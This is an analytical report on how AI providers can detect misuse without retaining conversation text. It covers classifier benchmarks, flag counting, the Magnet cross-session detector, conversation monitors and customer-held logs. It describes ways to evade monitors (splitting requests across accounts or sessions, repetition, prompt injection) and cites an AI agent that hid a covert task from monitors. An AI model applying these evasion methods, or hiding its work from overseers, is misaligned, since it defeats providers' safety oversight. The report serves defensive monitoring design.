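Newer evidence from Fable is narrower, covering only the technique that had prompted the US government's export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99 percent of cases. The figure shows that Anthropic could block a technique once it knew about it, but provides little evidence about techniques that nobody has reported.

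These tests also measure something slightly different from the danger described earlier. The bounty hunters needed one strategy that worked on many forbidden questions, but someone already growing a dangerous organism may need only one answer, and the question may look ordinary enough to need no jailbreak.

### Specialised detectors against general models

Companies that don't train their own classifiers can buy or download one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared such products with general language models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts in 11 categories of harm and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The table gives each system's detection rate for plainly worded harmful prompts in the two categories closest to catastrophic misuse, and its overall false positive rate, the share of innocent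 prompts it flagged.

| System | Type | Weapons of mass destruction | Malware and hacking | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 100% | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 100% | 93.3% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 63.3% | 90% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 20% | 53.3% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
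| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |

The weakest products mostly recognised the style of known jailbreaks, so they missed harmful questions asked directly. Among the specialised systems, NeMo did much better than the others and was the only one running on a general model, GPT-3.5. Detection seems to depend on how well the underlying model understands the text.

The perfect scores may overstate the detectors' accuracy. The rates move in steps of about 3.3 percentage points, which implies about 30 prompts per category, and a detector that misses one prompt in 20 would still catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single prompts, not responses or longer conversations, and had no access to the big laboratories' own classifiers. The models they tested are now old. The benchmark still supports Anthropic's choice to build its stronger classifier from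 a general model.

It also gives a reason to keep the classifier separate from the model that answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the prompts that it had classified as harmful in a separate test, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

### The same question from a vaccine laboratory

The hardest problem is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve a good purpose or a harmful one, and a better model would not remove it. Anthropic gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

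Suppose a vaccine developer asks why a virus culture has a low yield, and an attacker sends the same words. The classifier has only the text, so it must give both prompts the same score. The provider must then either obstruct the vaccine developer or risk helping the attacker. The attacker could also claim to work at a vaccine laboratory, and the classifier would have no way to check.

According to Anthropic, whether high-risk cybersecurity work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that screens one request at a time has very little of this context. It can use the conversation so far if the customer's software sends it with each request, but it has no access to earlier conversations or a colleague's. Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together.

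The provider knows whose account sent the request, so it can give vetted customers different filters. Anthropic's verification programmes work this way. The Frontier Model Forum considers such context-aware access experimental and notes that reliable credential checks are complex and may shut out legitimate users.

### Improving a classifier without reading customers' text

To improve a classifier, engineers need examples of the harmful requests it missed and the innocent ones it blocked. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's engineers have neither. Anthropic's may have some of the blocked requests, which would let them study false alarms but not misses.

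A provider that keeps no conversation content can still count flagged requests, but the counts are hard to interpret. It can test a new classifier by running it alongside the old one on zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic, without acting on the new one's results, and comparing how many requests each flags. If the new classifier flags 300 fewer requests a month, engineers cannot tell from the counts whether it has stopped flagging legitimate vaccine research or started missing an attacker's requests.

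Synthetic examples make up for much of the missing conversation data. For the August update to Fable's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, which sets the classifier's rules, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. That work took several weeks and produced the 85 percent fall in fallbacks, which is good evidence that better rules can greatly reduce false alarms.

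Synthetic data has limits. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could yield better classifiers. Substitute data can differ considerably from real traffic. They set the 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on Anthropic's real traffic the two refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent, respectively. A ZDR customer's traffic may differ even more, since a bank's software or a laboratory's analysis tool sends text very unlike public chat.

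Examples that users volunteer help mainly with false alarms. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its filters wrongly blocked, and a scientist whose work was interrupted has a reason to do so. A ZDR customer could also send a few blocked prompts with the confidential details removed. But an attacker whose request got through will not report it, so a provider depends on people it pays or invites to find what its filters miss. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around Fable's cybersecurity filters. Providers can also learn from the conversations of customers who allow retention, though an attack aimed at a specialist firm's tools may never appear there.

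Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and refined the filter afterwards, because waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It has since paused the general release of new advanced models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

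## Recognising misuse spread over many requests

Per-request screening can miss misuse spread over many requests, because a classifier might not block any one of them. A provider therefore also needs cross-request monitoring, which links requests, sessions or accounts to find patterns. Under ZDR, it has to do this without keeping the text. Banks have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem in cash transactions.

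### How banks add up split deposits

A US bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) with FinCEN when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not it suspects a crime. A customer who wants to avoid the report can split the money. Someone with $18,000 might deposit $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon, and neither deposit would reach the limit.

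Splitting cash for this purpose, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids, is a crime called structuring, even if the person earned the money honestly. The current online text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat cash transactions across all its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. In FinCEN's example, a man deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in a second account. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it must report $11,000.

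To track the daily total, a bank needs to remember only a name and a running sum that resets each morning. Customers can easily evade it by waiting a day or using another bank. The ban on structuring still applies to deposits spread over several days, so banks also look for longer patterns and report them as suspicious. FinCEN can also lower the limit in particular places. According to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026), certain businesses in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 until March 1, 2027. Someone splitting $18,000 there to avoid a report would need at least 19 transactions instead of two.

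These rules produce many reports that law enforcement never opens. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million CTRs in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by Orrick (2026). The letter cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of CTRs. GAO also found that the adding-up rules sometimes confused institutions, and that some law enforcement agencies learned nothing useful from large reports that lumped unrelated people together. MLex reported that lawmakers from both parties have pressed FinCEN to raise the $10,000 limit. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) adds that the Treasury may also take account of how long a bank has known a customer. Even unread reports may be useful, because they push criminals into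 splitting deposits, which a bank can often see.

Banks can detect misuse spread over many cash transactions by adding up the amounts, because cash is measured in dollars. Requests to an AI model have no such unit. Ten questions about cell biology are not equivalent to one question about a weapon, so an AI provider must first decide what to count.

### Misuse that one request does not show

Someone can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Other misuse is visible mainly in its scale or persistence. Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic mentions espionage and data-extortion campaigns, which its classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together. OpenAI also mentions people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. In August 2026, OpenAI described its existing safety systems for ZDR customers as evaluating each interaction individually,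 but its thresholds for suspicious cyber activity suggest that it also adds up some of the results across interactions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. Their targets included government agencies and companies in education, energy, health care and finance. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, broke into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

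The group used Claude to coordinate much of this work. A lead AI agent divided tasks among many subagents that ran in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume where the last one had stopped. Thirteen more agents collected material from websites on a schedule. Another part of the operation searched security products for unknown flaws and kept running while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

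Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites the operation to explain why screening each request separately is not enough. The operation shows that attackers now carry work from one session to the next. It is weaker evidence that only monitoring across requests could have caught them, because some of their requests, such as those for working attack code, were probably suspicious on their own. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but did not explain in its description of the case how it found the group.

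### Counting weak flags

The simplest signal to count is a classifier's flags. A filter that blocks requests has to be fairly reliable, but a provider can also run a more sensitive classifier whose individual flags are too unreliable to justify blocking. These weak flags become informative when they accumulate over many requests.

Suppose that weak flags fire on 2 percent of an innocent account's requests and 10 percent of a malicious one's, and that each account sends 200 requests. The innocent account will produce 4 flags on average and the malicious one 20. The actual numbers will vary, and the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation of how much. If the expected number of flags is λ, the probability of getting exactly k is

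e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The chance of 12 or more flags is 1 minus the sum of this expression for k from 0 to 11. That is about 98 percent for the malicious account and 0.09 percent for the innocent one. An alert at 12 flags therefore separates the two very well, though the number of false alerts depends on how many innocent accounts the provider has. An alert at the first flag would be useless because it would also catch 98 percent of the innocent accounts.

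The provider only has to store the number of requests and the number of flags for each account. It needs the request count because an innocent account that sends 600 requests will receive 12 false flags on average.

An attacker can defeat the count by using several accounts. The table shows the effect of dividing the same 200 requests equally among them when the provider still alerts at 12 flags.

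| Accounts used | Expected flags per account | Chance that at least one account triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98% |
| 2 | 10 | 51% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5% |

When a misuser splits requests across five accounts, each account produces as many flags as an innocent customer's. Each has sent only 40 requests, though, so its flags are still unusually frequent, and the provider could instead alert at 4 flags in 40 requests. That would restore the 98 percent chance of catching at least one of the five accounts. But an innocent account that sends 200 requests would be checked five times, once for every 40 requests, and its chance of triggering an alert would rise from 0.09 percent to about 4.5 percent.

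Resetting counts too often weakens detection in the same way. Suppose the provider resets its counts every 30 days and the attacker spreads the 200 requests evenly over 150 days. Each count then covers 40 requests and 4 expected flags, so the chance of an alert falls to 0.5 percent again, even if the attacker never changes accounts. Anthropic's Covered Models normally require 30 days of retained text, and a laboratory project can easily take longer than that. A provider could keep monthly counts for a year using almost no storage, and with much less risk to the customer's secrets than if it stored the conversations.

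Real attackers do change accounts. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media in the spring of 2026 and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist rotated the keys, so the traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' own. Linking accounts by payment details would not have helped, because the keys' owners were paying.

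The example also assumes that all innocent accounts behave alike. An honest toxicology laboratory might set off weak flags on 6 percent of its requests, or 12 in 200, and would have a 54 percent chance of triggering the alert. A provider could compare each customer with its own past behaviour rather than with a fixed limit, but if a customer was malicious from the start, the baseline would already include the misuse.

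### Magnet and the parts a user has collected

Counting flags fails if the requests raise no more flags than ordinary ones. Isak and Dressman tried to solve this in *Magnet* (August 2026) by recording what a user had obtained from the model.

Researchers first gave nine models two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. They delivered each goal in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions with fresh agents. They ran each combination of model, goal and delivery method 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A language model graded the combined output against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it met at least half the points. The average success rate was 18.7 percent for one prompt, 26 percent for one conversation and 37.4 percent for separate sessions. The models also refused less often when the work was split across separate sessions.

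The average covers widely different results across models. Dividing the task made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met none of the checklist's points for the weapon, however the task was delivered. A better-trained model may therefore reduce the need for cross-session detection, although 20 runs per combination are too few to rank the models.

The Magnet detector starts with a list of capabilities written by experts. A capability is something concrete that a user could obtain from the model and combine with other things to cause harm. The experts also specify which capabilities each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, but not the user's prompts, and marks each capability 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. The system then combines the new marks with the user's earlier ones by a logical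 OR, so a capability stays at 1 once any session has produced it.

Suppose the list has six capabilities and one kind of attack needs the first four. A user's first session is recorded as 100000 and the second as 001000, so the combined record is 101000, which includes two of the four capabilities. A third session that repeats the first changes nothing. If a fourth is recorded as 000100, the combined record becomes 101100, and the system raises an alert if its threshold for that attack is three of the four capabilities.

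A list of 1,000 capabilities needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, per user, so lists for ten million users would take up 1.25 gigabytes. Isak and Dressman did not design Magnet for ZDR, but a provider could mark the list while processing the text and then delete the text.

The evaluation compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, called compression, picked the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, and asked a language model for a single verdict. The innocent cases came from WildChat and from failed attack attempts. The published percentages fit a split of 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases, and the counts in the table assume that split. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks.

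| Detector | Attacks caught | Innocent cases flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compression | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | 95.5% |

Linking sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught over 60 percent more attacks than the one that did not. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector, which could easily be chance. The compression detector needs the text of old messages, which a ZDR provider does not have, so the important result for ZDR is that a few bits per user worked about as well as a selection of the user's actual messages.

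Isak and Dressman also tested whether an attacker could hide the evidence by adding harmless sessions or repeating messages. They write in their introduction that harmless sessions weakened the compression detector, but in their test the detectors' accuracy hardly changed. Repetition had more effect. When they repeated one attack session's messages 25 times, the compression detector's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent, because the copies crowded other messages out of its 20 places. Magnet's recall varied between 62 and 73 percent. Repetition should not affect Magnet's logical OR, so the variation probably came from the language model marking the same sessions differently on different runs. At 15 repetitions, the compression detector had higher recall than Magnet, at 71 percent against 62.

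The study covers only phishing and one crude weapon, and it assumes that an attacker stays on one user ID. The experts' list can only catch attacks that someone thought of beforehand. Magnet also needs a language model to read every session, which takes far more compute than a linear probe.

Another difficulty is that marks never expire. An honest web developer might collect most of the parts of a phishing kit over several years, and a vaccine laboratory might collect most of the capabilities on a list for biological weapons within months. Isak and Dressman leave the user's intent out of the record because a user can easily misstate it, but a provider would then need other information, such as its vetting file, to tell the laboratory from an attacker.

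### Monitors that follow a whole conversation

A ZDR provider still has some history when a customer's software resends the conversation with each request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measured how much that history helps in detecting misuse.

Their benchmark has about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools, and covers two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless counterparts for both and 1,644 conversations in which the agent refuses to continue. The researchers took the tasks from existing test collections and used one model, Gemma 4, to write the agent's replies and simulate the tools.

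They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models that rated how suspicious each step was from 1 to 10. They measured recall at a threshold that flagged at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. They also checked whether a monitor's first flag fell within the "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The table shows four monitors running on Gemma 4.

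| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Whole conversation so far | The tasks taken together | 96% | 17% | None within the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Extracts from the conversation | The extracts | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

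History raised recall on decomposition attacks from 78 percent to about 95 percent, but more history alone was not enough. The monitor that judged the user's tasks did no better than chance at distinguishing successful injections from harmless conversations, because in an injection the user's task is innocent. Pramod and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which an agent spread a covert task over several code changes and evaded monitors that merely saw more history. Only a monitor that tracked mounting suspicion caught it. This supports keeping a running record, although the attacker in that experiment was the AI agent itself.

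When monitors missed the window on decomposition attacks, they nearly always flagged too early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag is a serious fault if it stops a customer's software during honest work, but it matters less if it only adds one to a count. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as mistakes because no harm followed, but a refused request for a weapon is useful evidence for a provider counting flags to find malicious accounts.

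The 10 percent limit is the main reason for caution. Anthropic's deployed filter flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, a rate 200 times lower, and recall would probably be much lower at such a strict setting. The benchmark cannot measure recall at that rate because its evaluation set has only about 525 harmless conversations for decomposition, so a single false flag already amounts to 0.2 percent. Language models also labelled where the harm began, and in a check of 40 conversations, two of them chose exactly the same message only 67.5 percent of the time. The monitors linked messages within one conversation, so the results do not show whether they could recognise a user who returns a week later.

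### What a provider could keep instead of the text

To recognise that user, the provider has to store something after the conversation ends. The table compares the main options. The last column is a judgement based on the two companies' published terms, and a customer's contract may differ.

| Signal | What it detects | What it reveals about content | Allowed under ZDR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag counts | Repeated attempts at something forbidden | The category of harm, little else | Yes at Anthropic, probably at OpenAI |
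| Scores by topic | A move into a dangerous subject, or an unusual mix of subjects | An outline of the customer's work | Probably, if the topics are broad |
| Capability marks, as in Magnet | Parts of an attack collected over time | What kinds of help the user received | Unclear |
| Embeddings | Reworded versions of a prompt, related questions from different accounts | Often most of the text | Probably not |
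| Short summaries | Almost any pattern a reader could notice | The substance of the conversation | No |
| Hashed user identifiers | Which requests came from the same person | Nothing | Yes |
| Timing and volume | Automation, sudden growth, activity at odd hours | Very little | Yes |

Counting flags is the most clearly permitted method, since Anthropic openly keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR) and OpenAI probably does too. Microsoft uses a similar method to monitor Azure OpenAI, its cloud version of OpenAI's models. Classifiers assign each prompt and response a category and a severity, and the system looks for recurring content or behaviour.

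Scores by topic can reveal what a customer is working on. If a drug company's toxicology scores rise sharply in March, a competitor who sees them can guess that it has started a new project. Ten broad topics reveal much less than a thousand narrow ones. Magnet's capability marks raise the same concern, because each mark records that the model gave a particular kind of help. A provider could describe the marks as classifier results, but a customer who had agreed to let it store a few safety scores might reasonably object to a list of 1,000.

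An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are well suited to catching best-of-N jailbreaking because all the variations will have nearly the same embedding. But in 2023, researchers at Cornell University recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings, so a provider that stores embeddings of a law firm's prompts is storing something close to the prompts. The provider could instead hold the embeddings in memory for a few minutes to catch a burst of variations, then delete them and keep only the number of near-duplicates.

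A cryptographic hash is safer but much less useful for this purpose. It turns a text into a short string that nobody can directly reverse, but changing one letter of the text changes the whole string, so a hash can detect exact repeats but misses every variation. Anthropic already allows a limited use of hashes under ZDR. One optional feature briefly keeps a fingerprint of hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next.

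Hashes work better for identifying users, because a user's identifier stays the same from one request to the next, and OpenAI's safety identifier depends on this. Counting flags by user helps most in a busy account. At the biotechnology firm with 12 employees and 3,000 flags a month, the provider could not notice 40 more from a stolen login in the firm's total. The average for each employee is 250, with typical variation of about 16, and the thief raises one employee's count to 290. The increase is 2.5 times the typical variation, enough to justify a closer look. But the provider depends on the customer's software to attach the right identifier to each request, and a thief who has the company's API key can send any identifier, or a new one each time.

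Providers can monitor timing and volume without a classifier. The group that targeted 50 organisations ran agents on a schedule, and its research continued while its operators were away. An account with that pattern would look different from one whose users stop work at night. But a company that runs automated tests overnight would look much the same, so timing is best used to decide which accounts' other signals to examine more closely.

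Each provider also decides where to draw the line between content and metadata. OpenAI classes a "structured output schema", the template a customer writes for the model's answers, as system data, along with billing and usage records. A template with a field for each symptom of a rare disease would reveal something about the patients. Anthropic stores such templates for up to 24 hours after their last use, even under ZDR, and tells customers with health data to keep patient information out of them.

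Privacy law generally restricts how a provider uses these signals but doesn't ban them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and it still applies to an employee's hashed name if someone can match the hash to the employee. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that such data can be non-personal for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. That ruling might help a provider whose customers do the hashing with a secret key. Otherwise the provider needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, and must limit what it keeps and for how long. Keeping counts and timing should usually meet these requirements. Summaries and embeddings of medical or legal conversations would be much harder to justify because they contain sensitive information from those conversations.

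Apart from timing, volume and identifiers, these signals also depend on what the provider chose to measure when each request arrived. If experts add a capability to their list in June, the provider cannot check May's requests for it, because the text is gone. An attacker who collected the relevant part in May would start June with nothing on record for that capability.

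## Monitoring records that the customer holds

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a way to keep the text of conversations for later checks without letting their employees read it. Both rely mainly on customer-held records, which are conversation logs that the customer stores in its own cloud account and that the provider's automated systems may read. If experts add a capability to their list in June, the provider's software can search May's conversations for it, as long as the customer still has them.

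OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted PSP with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which many regulated companies found difficult to accept. On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November. While Anthropic finished EFS, it gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1.

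### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the data

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks Claude Fable 5.2 to review some code, and the bank has set up EFS with its own storage and its own encryption key. The data then takes this route:

1. Anthropic's classifiers screen the request while the model processes it, as they do for any customer.
2. Anthropic sends a copy of the prompt and response to the bank's storage at Amazon or Google. Its documentation calls this copy "Sealed Safety Data". As Pogorelec reports, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
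3. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the bank's recent traffic, in which new records replace the oldest ones. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a login.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case, which the bank can collect from its storage or through an API.
5. The bank's security staff investigate, using the conversations in their own storage.

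Anthropic's Safety Case is an alert file about suspected misuse or about an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. Engineers normally use "safety case" to mean a structured argument that a system, such as a nuclear plant, is safe enough to operate. The alert file contains no prompts or responses, so the bank can feed it into its ordinary security software without copying confidential text there, but nobody can tell from the file alone whether the alert is right.

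Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. A company could, for example, leave its logs with Anthropic and turn off only the review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, reads, writes and outgoing data. A customer that sends a million requests a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would accumulate 600 gigabytes in 30 days. Storing that data costs roughly $14 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte, a common cloud price. Sending it all out of the cloud once, at 9 cents per gigabyte, costs $54. A monitor outside the customer's cloud that reread all 30 days of data every day would therefore cost about $1,600 a month, which might be a noticeable expense for a small laboratory, though hardly for a large bank.

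The customer also loses some features under EFS. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run sessions on its hosted agent service. With the most capable models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a template. Some other features still work but are not covered by the arrangement, as under ordinary ZDR. For example, Anthropic's code execution tool may keep data for up to 30 days.

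It is less clear whether an Anthropic employee could ever read an EFS customer's conversations. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review them. Anthropic's announcement is slightly weaker, saying that no human review by its employees is "required". Scott DePasquale, who heads a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, said that eight of its members had worked out the conditions for human review, among other things. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes him but does not list those conditions.

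Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations adds to the doubt. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". Read literally, that heading covers EFS, so the exception would undercut the promise to keep no copies. Anthropic may have written the exception for the older arrangement, which it now calls Legacy ZDR, but a customer that cares whether it applies to EFS should have that settled in its contract.

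### Private Safety Processing and Private Retention

OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing (PSP) in two forms that differ mainly in where the text is stored. Under ZDR with PSP, the customer must set up storage it controls and meet the technical and operational requirements in OpenAI's setup guide. OpenAI's software then looks for patterns across related interactions.

When the software finds a pattern, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer's access. Its staff do not see the conversation. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and choose to share some of the text in an appeal.

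A signal this narrow reveals very little. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five severity levels, each alert could take only 100 values, which is less than 7 bits of information (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). A free-text summary of the same alert could reveal the customer's whole project. But OpenAI could also learn very little from those 7 bits about whether the alert is correct.

Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI formerly called Eyes Off, stores the text in encrypted abuse logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI excludes those logs from human review, except for suspected child abuse images or when the law requires review.

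In August, OpenAI presented storage on its own servers as an option it was developing for customers. By November, its documentation allowed it to impose Private Retention on a customer when it withdrew ZDR for particular models. OpenAI could therefore store a customer's conversations with a new model even though the customer had signed up for ZDR. Private Retention also doesn't cover OpenAI's embeddings and image generation interfaces, which can run under ZDR.

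OpenAI reserves a stronger measure, Safety Retention, for cases where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. Customers need to distinguish Safety Retention from the weaker measure, because whether OpenAI staff can see their text depends on which notice they receive.

Private Retention may also hold less than a full log. For its Decisions API, which it says follows the same policy as the Responses API, OpenAI states that it may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests". Sampling weakens cross-request monitoring considerably. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 10 percent of unflagged requests, and an attacker split a job into four requests that raised no flags. The chance that the log would contain at least two of them is

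1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5 percent

The chance that it would contain all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If OpenAI instead kept everything from a 10 percent sample of accounts, it would have a 10 percent chance of holding the whole attack.

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Anthropic EFS with ZDR | OpenAI ZDR with PSP | OpenAI Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text goes | Customer's cloud storage | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
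| Who holds the key | Customer, if it chooses to | Customer | Customer, under the August plan |
| What reads the text | Anthropic's automated monitoring | OpenAI's automated monitoring | OpenAI's automated monitoring |
| Period | A rolling window | Related interactions over time | Probably up to 30 days, as for other abuse logs |
| What leaves the monitor | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | Full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI | Full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI |
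| Review by provider's staff | Not required | Only of text the customer shares | Only if the law requires it, or if the customer shares text |

The largest difference is who can act on an alert. OpenAI explicitly gives itself enough information to cut off a customer. In its September announcement, Anthropic described flags going "directly to the customer", whose staff "take it from there". That suits a bank whose employee has lost a password. It would do much less if a company's own managers were misusing the AI, unless Anthropic also receives some signal. Anthropic would probably still have the classifier results from per-request screening, as it does under ordinary ZDR.

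### What the customer's key protects against

Customer-managed keys usually rely on envelope encryption, which uses one key to protect the text and a second key to protect the first. OpenAI documents the method for its Enterprise Key Management service:

1. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the text with it.
2. OpenAI asks the customer's key service, at Amazon for example, to encrypt the data key with a master key. The master key never leaves that service.
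3. OpenAI stores the encrypted text next to the encrypted data key and has no master key to open either.
4. To read the text later, OpenAI's software sends the encrypted data key back to the customer's key service. If the software still has permission, the service decrypts the data key and returns it.

A thief who copied the storage would get nothing readable. The customer also gets a record of how often the provider uses the key. Anthropic says that in its own version, the customer's cloud audit logs show every operation Anthropic performs with the key. Those entries show when Anthropic's software requested decryption but not what it did with the text afterwards. One entry may also cover many conversations if they share a data key.

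The weak point is step 4. An employee who could run a program with the monitoring software's permissions could use the key service to decrypt the text without having a copy of the customer's key, and the service would handle this as an ordinary request. OpenAI says that its staff cannot read the text because they have no copy of the key, but that also depends on its internal rules about who can run or change the monitoring software.

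It is also unclear which data the customer's key covers. In August, OpenAI said that customer-controlled keys would encrypt the content it stored for PSP. Its November documentation describes Private Retention logs as encrypted, and separately applies Enterprise Key Management to the application state that features save. A customer that relies on the August promise should confirm that its key covers the Private Retention logs.

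### Proving which program reads the text

Confidential computing addresses the problem of an employee running the wrong program. The processor encrypts an area of memory with a key that stays inside the chip. A program in that area can work on readable text, but the server's administrators and operating system cannot read it. If a customer's key service released its data keys only to programs in such areas, an OpenAI or Anthropic employee with full control of the server would still see only encrypted memory.

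The customer then needs to know which program is inside. Remote attestation supplies the proof in four steps:

1. When the program loads, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that its manufacturer has vouched for.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
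4. If both checks succeed, the service releases the data key to that program. Otherwise the text stays encrypted.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Someone the customer trusts has to read the code and confirm that it sends out only an alert. If the provider published the code, attackers could study the detector and practise evading it. An independent auditor could examine the code in private instead, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

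Updates are another difficulty. When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, it wants to change its detector the same day, and every change produces a new measurement. If each of several hundred customers had to approve the new version, some would run the old detector for weeks. If the provider could approve its own updates, a dishonest or compromised employee could approve a program that copied the text. Requiring the auditor's signature on each version would be a reasonable compromise if the auditor worked quickly.

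The hardware can also fail. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel server by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to its memory. With such a key, an attacker could forge proof that the right program was running. The attack required physical access to the server, which few people have, but a provider's data-centre staff do.

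Protecting only the monitor would leave a larger gap. The model needs the prompt in readable form, so the text passes through the provider's servers before any log exists. An employee who could read those servers' memory could see the text without the log. Confidential computing gives a strong guarantee only if the provider also runs the model and its classifiers inside protected memory.

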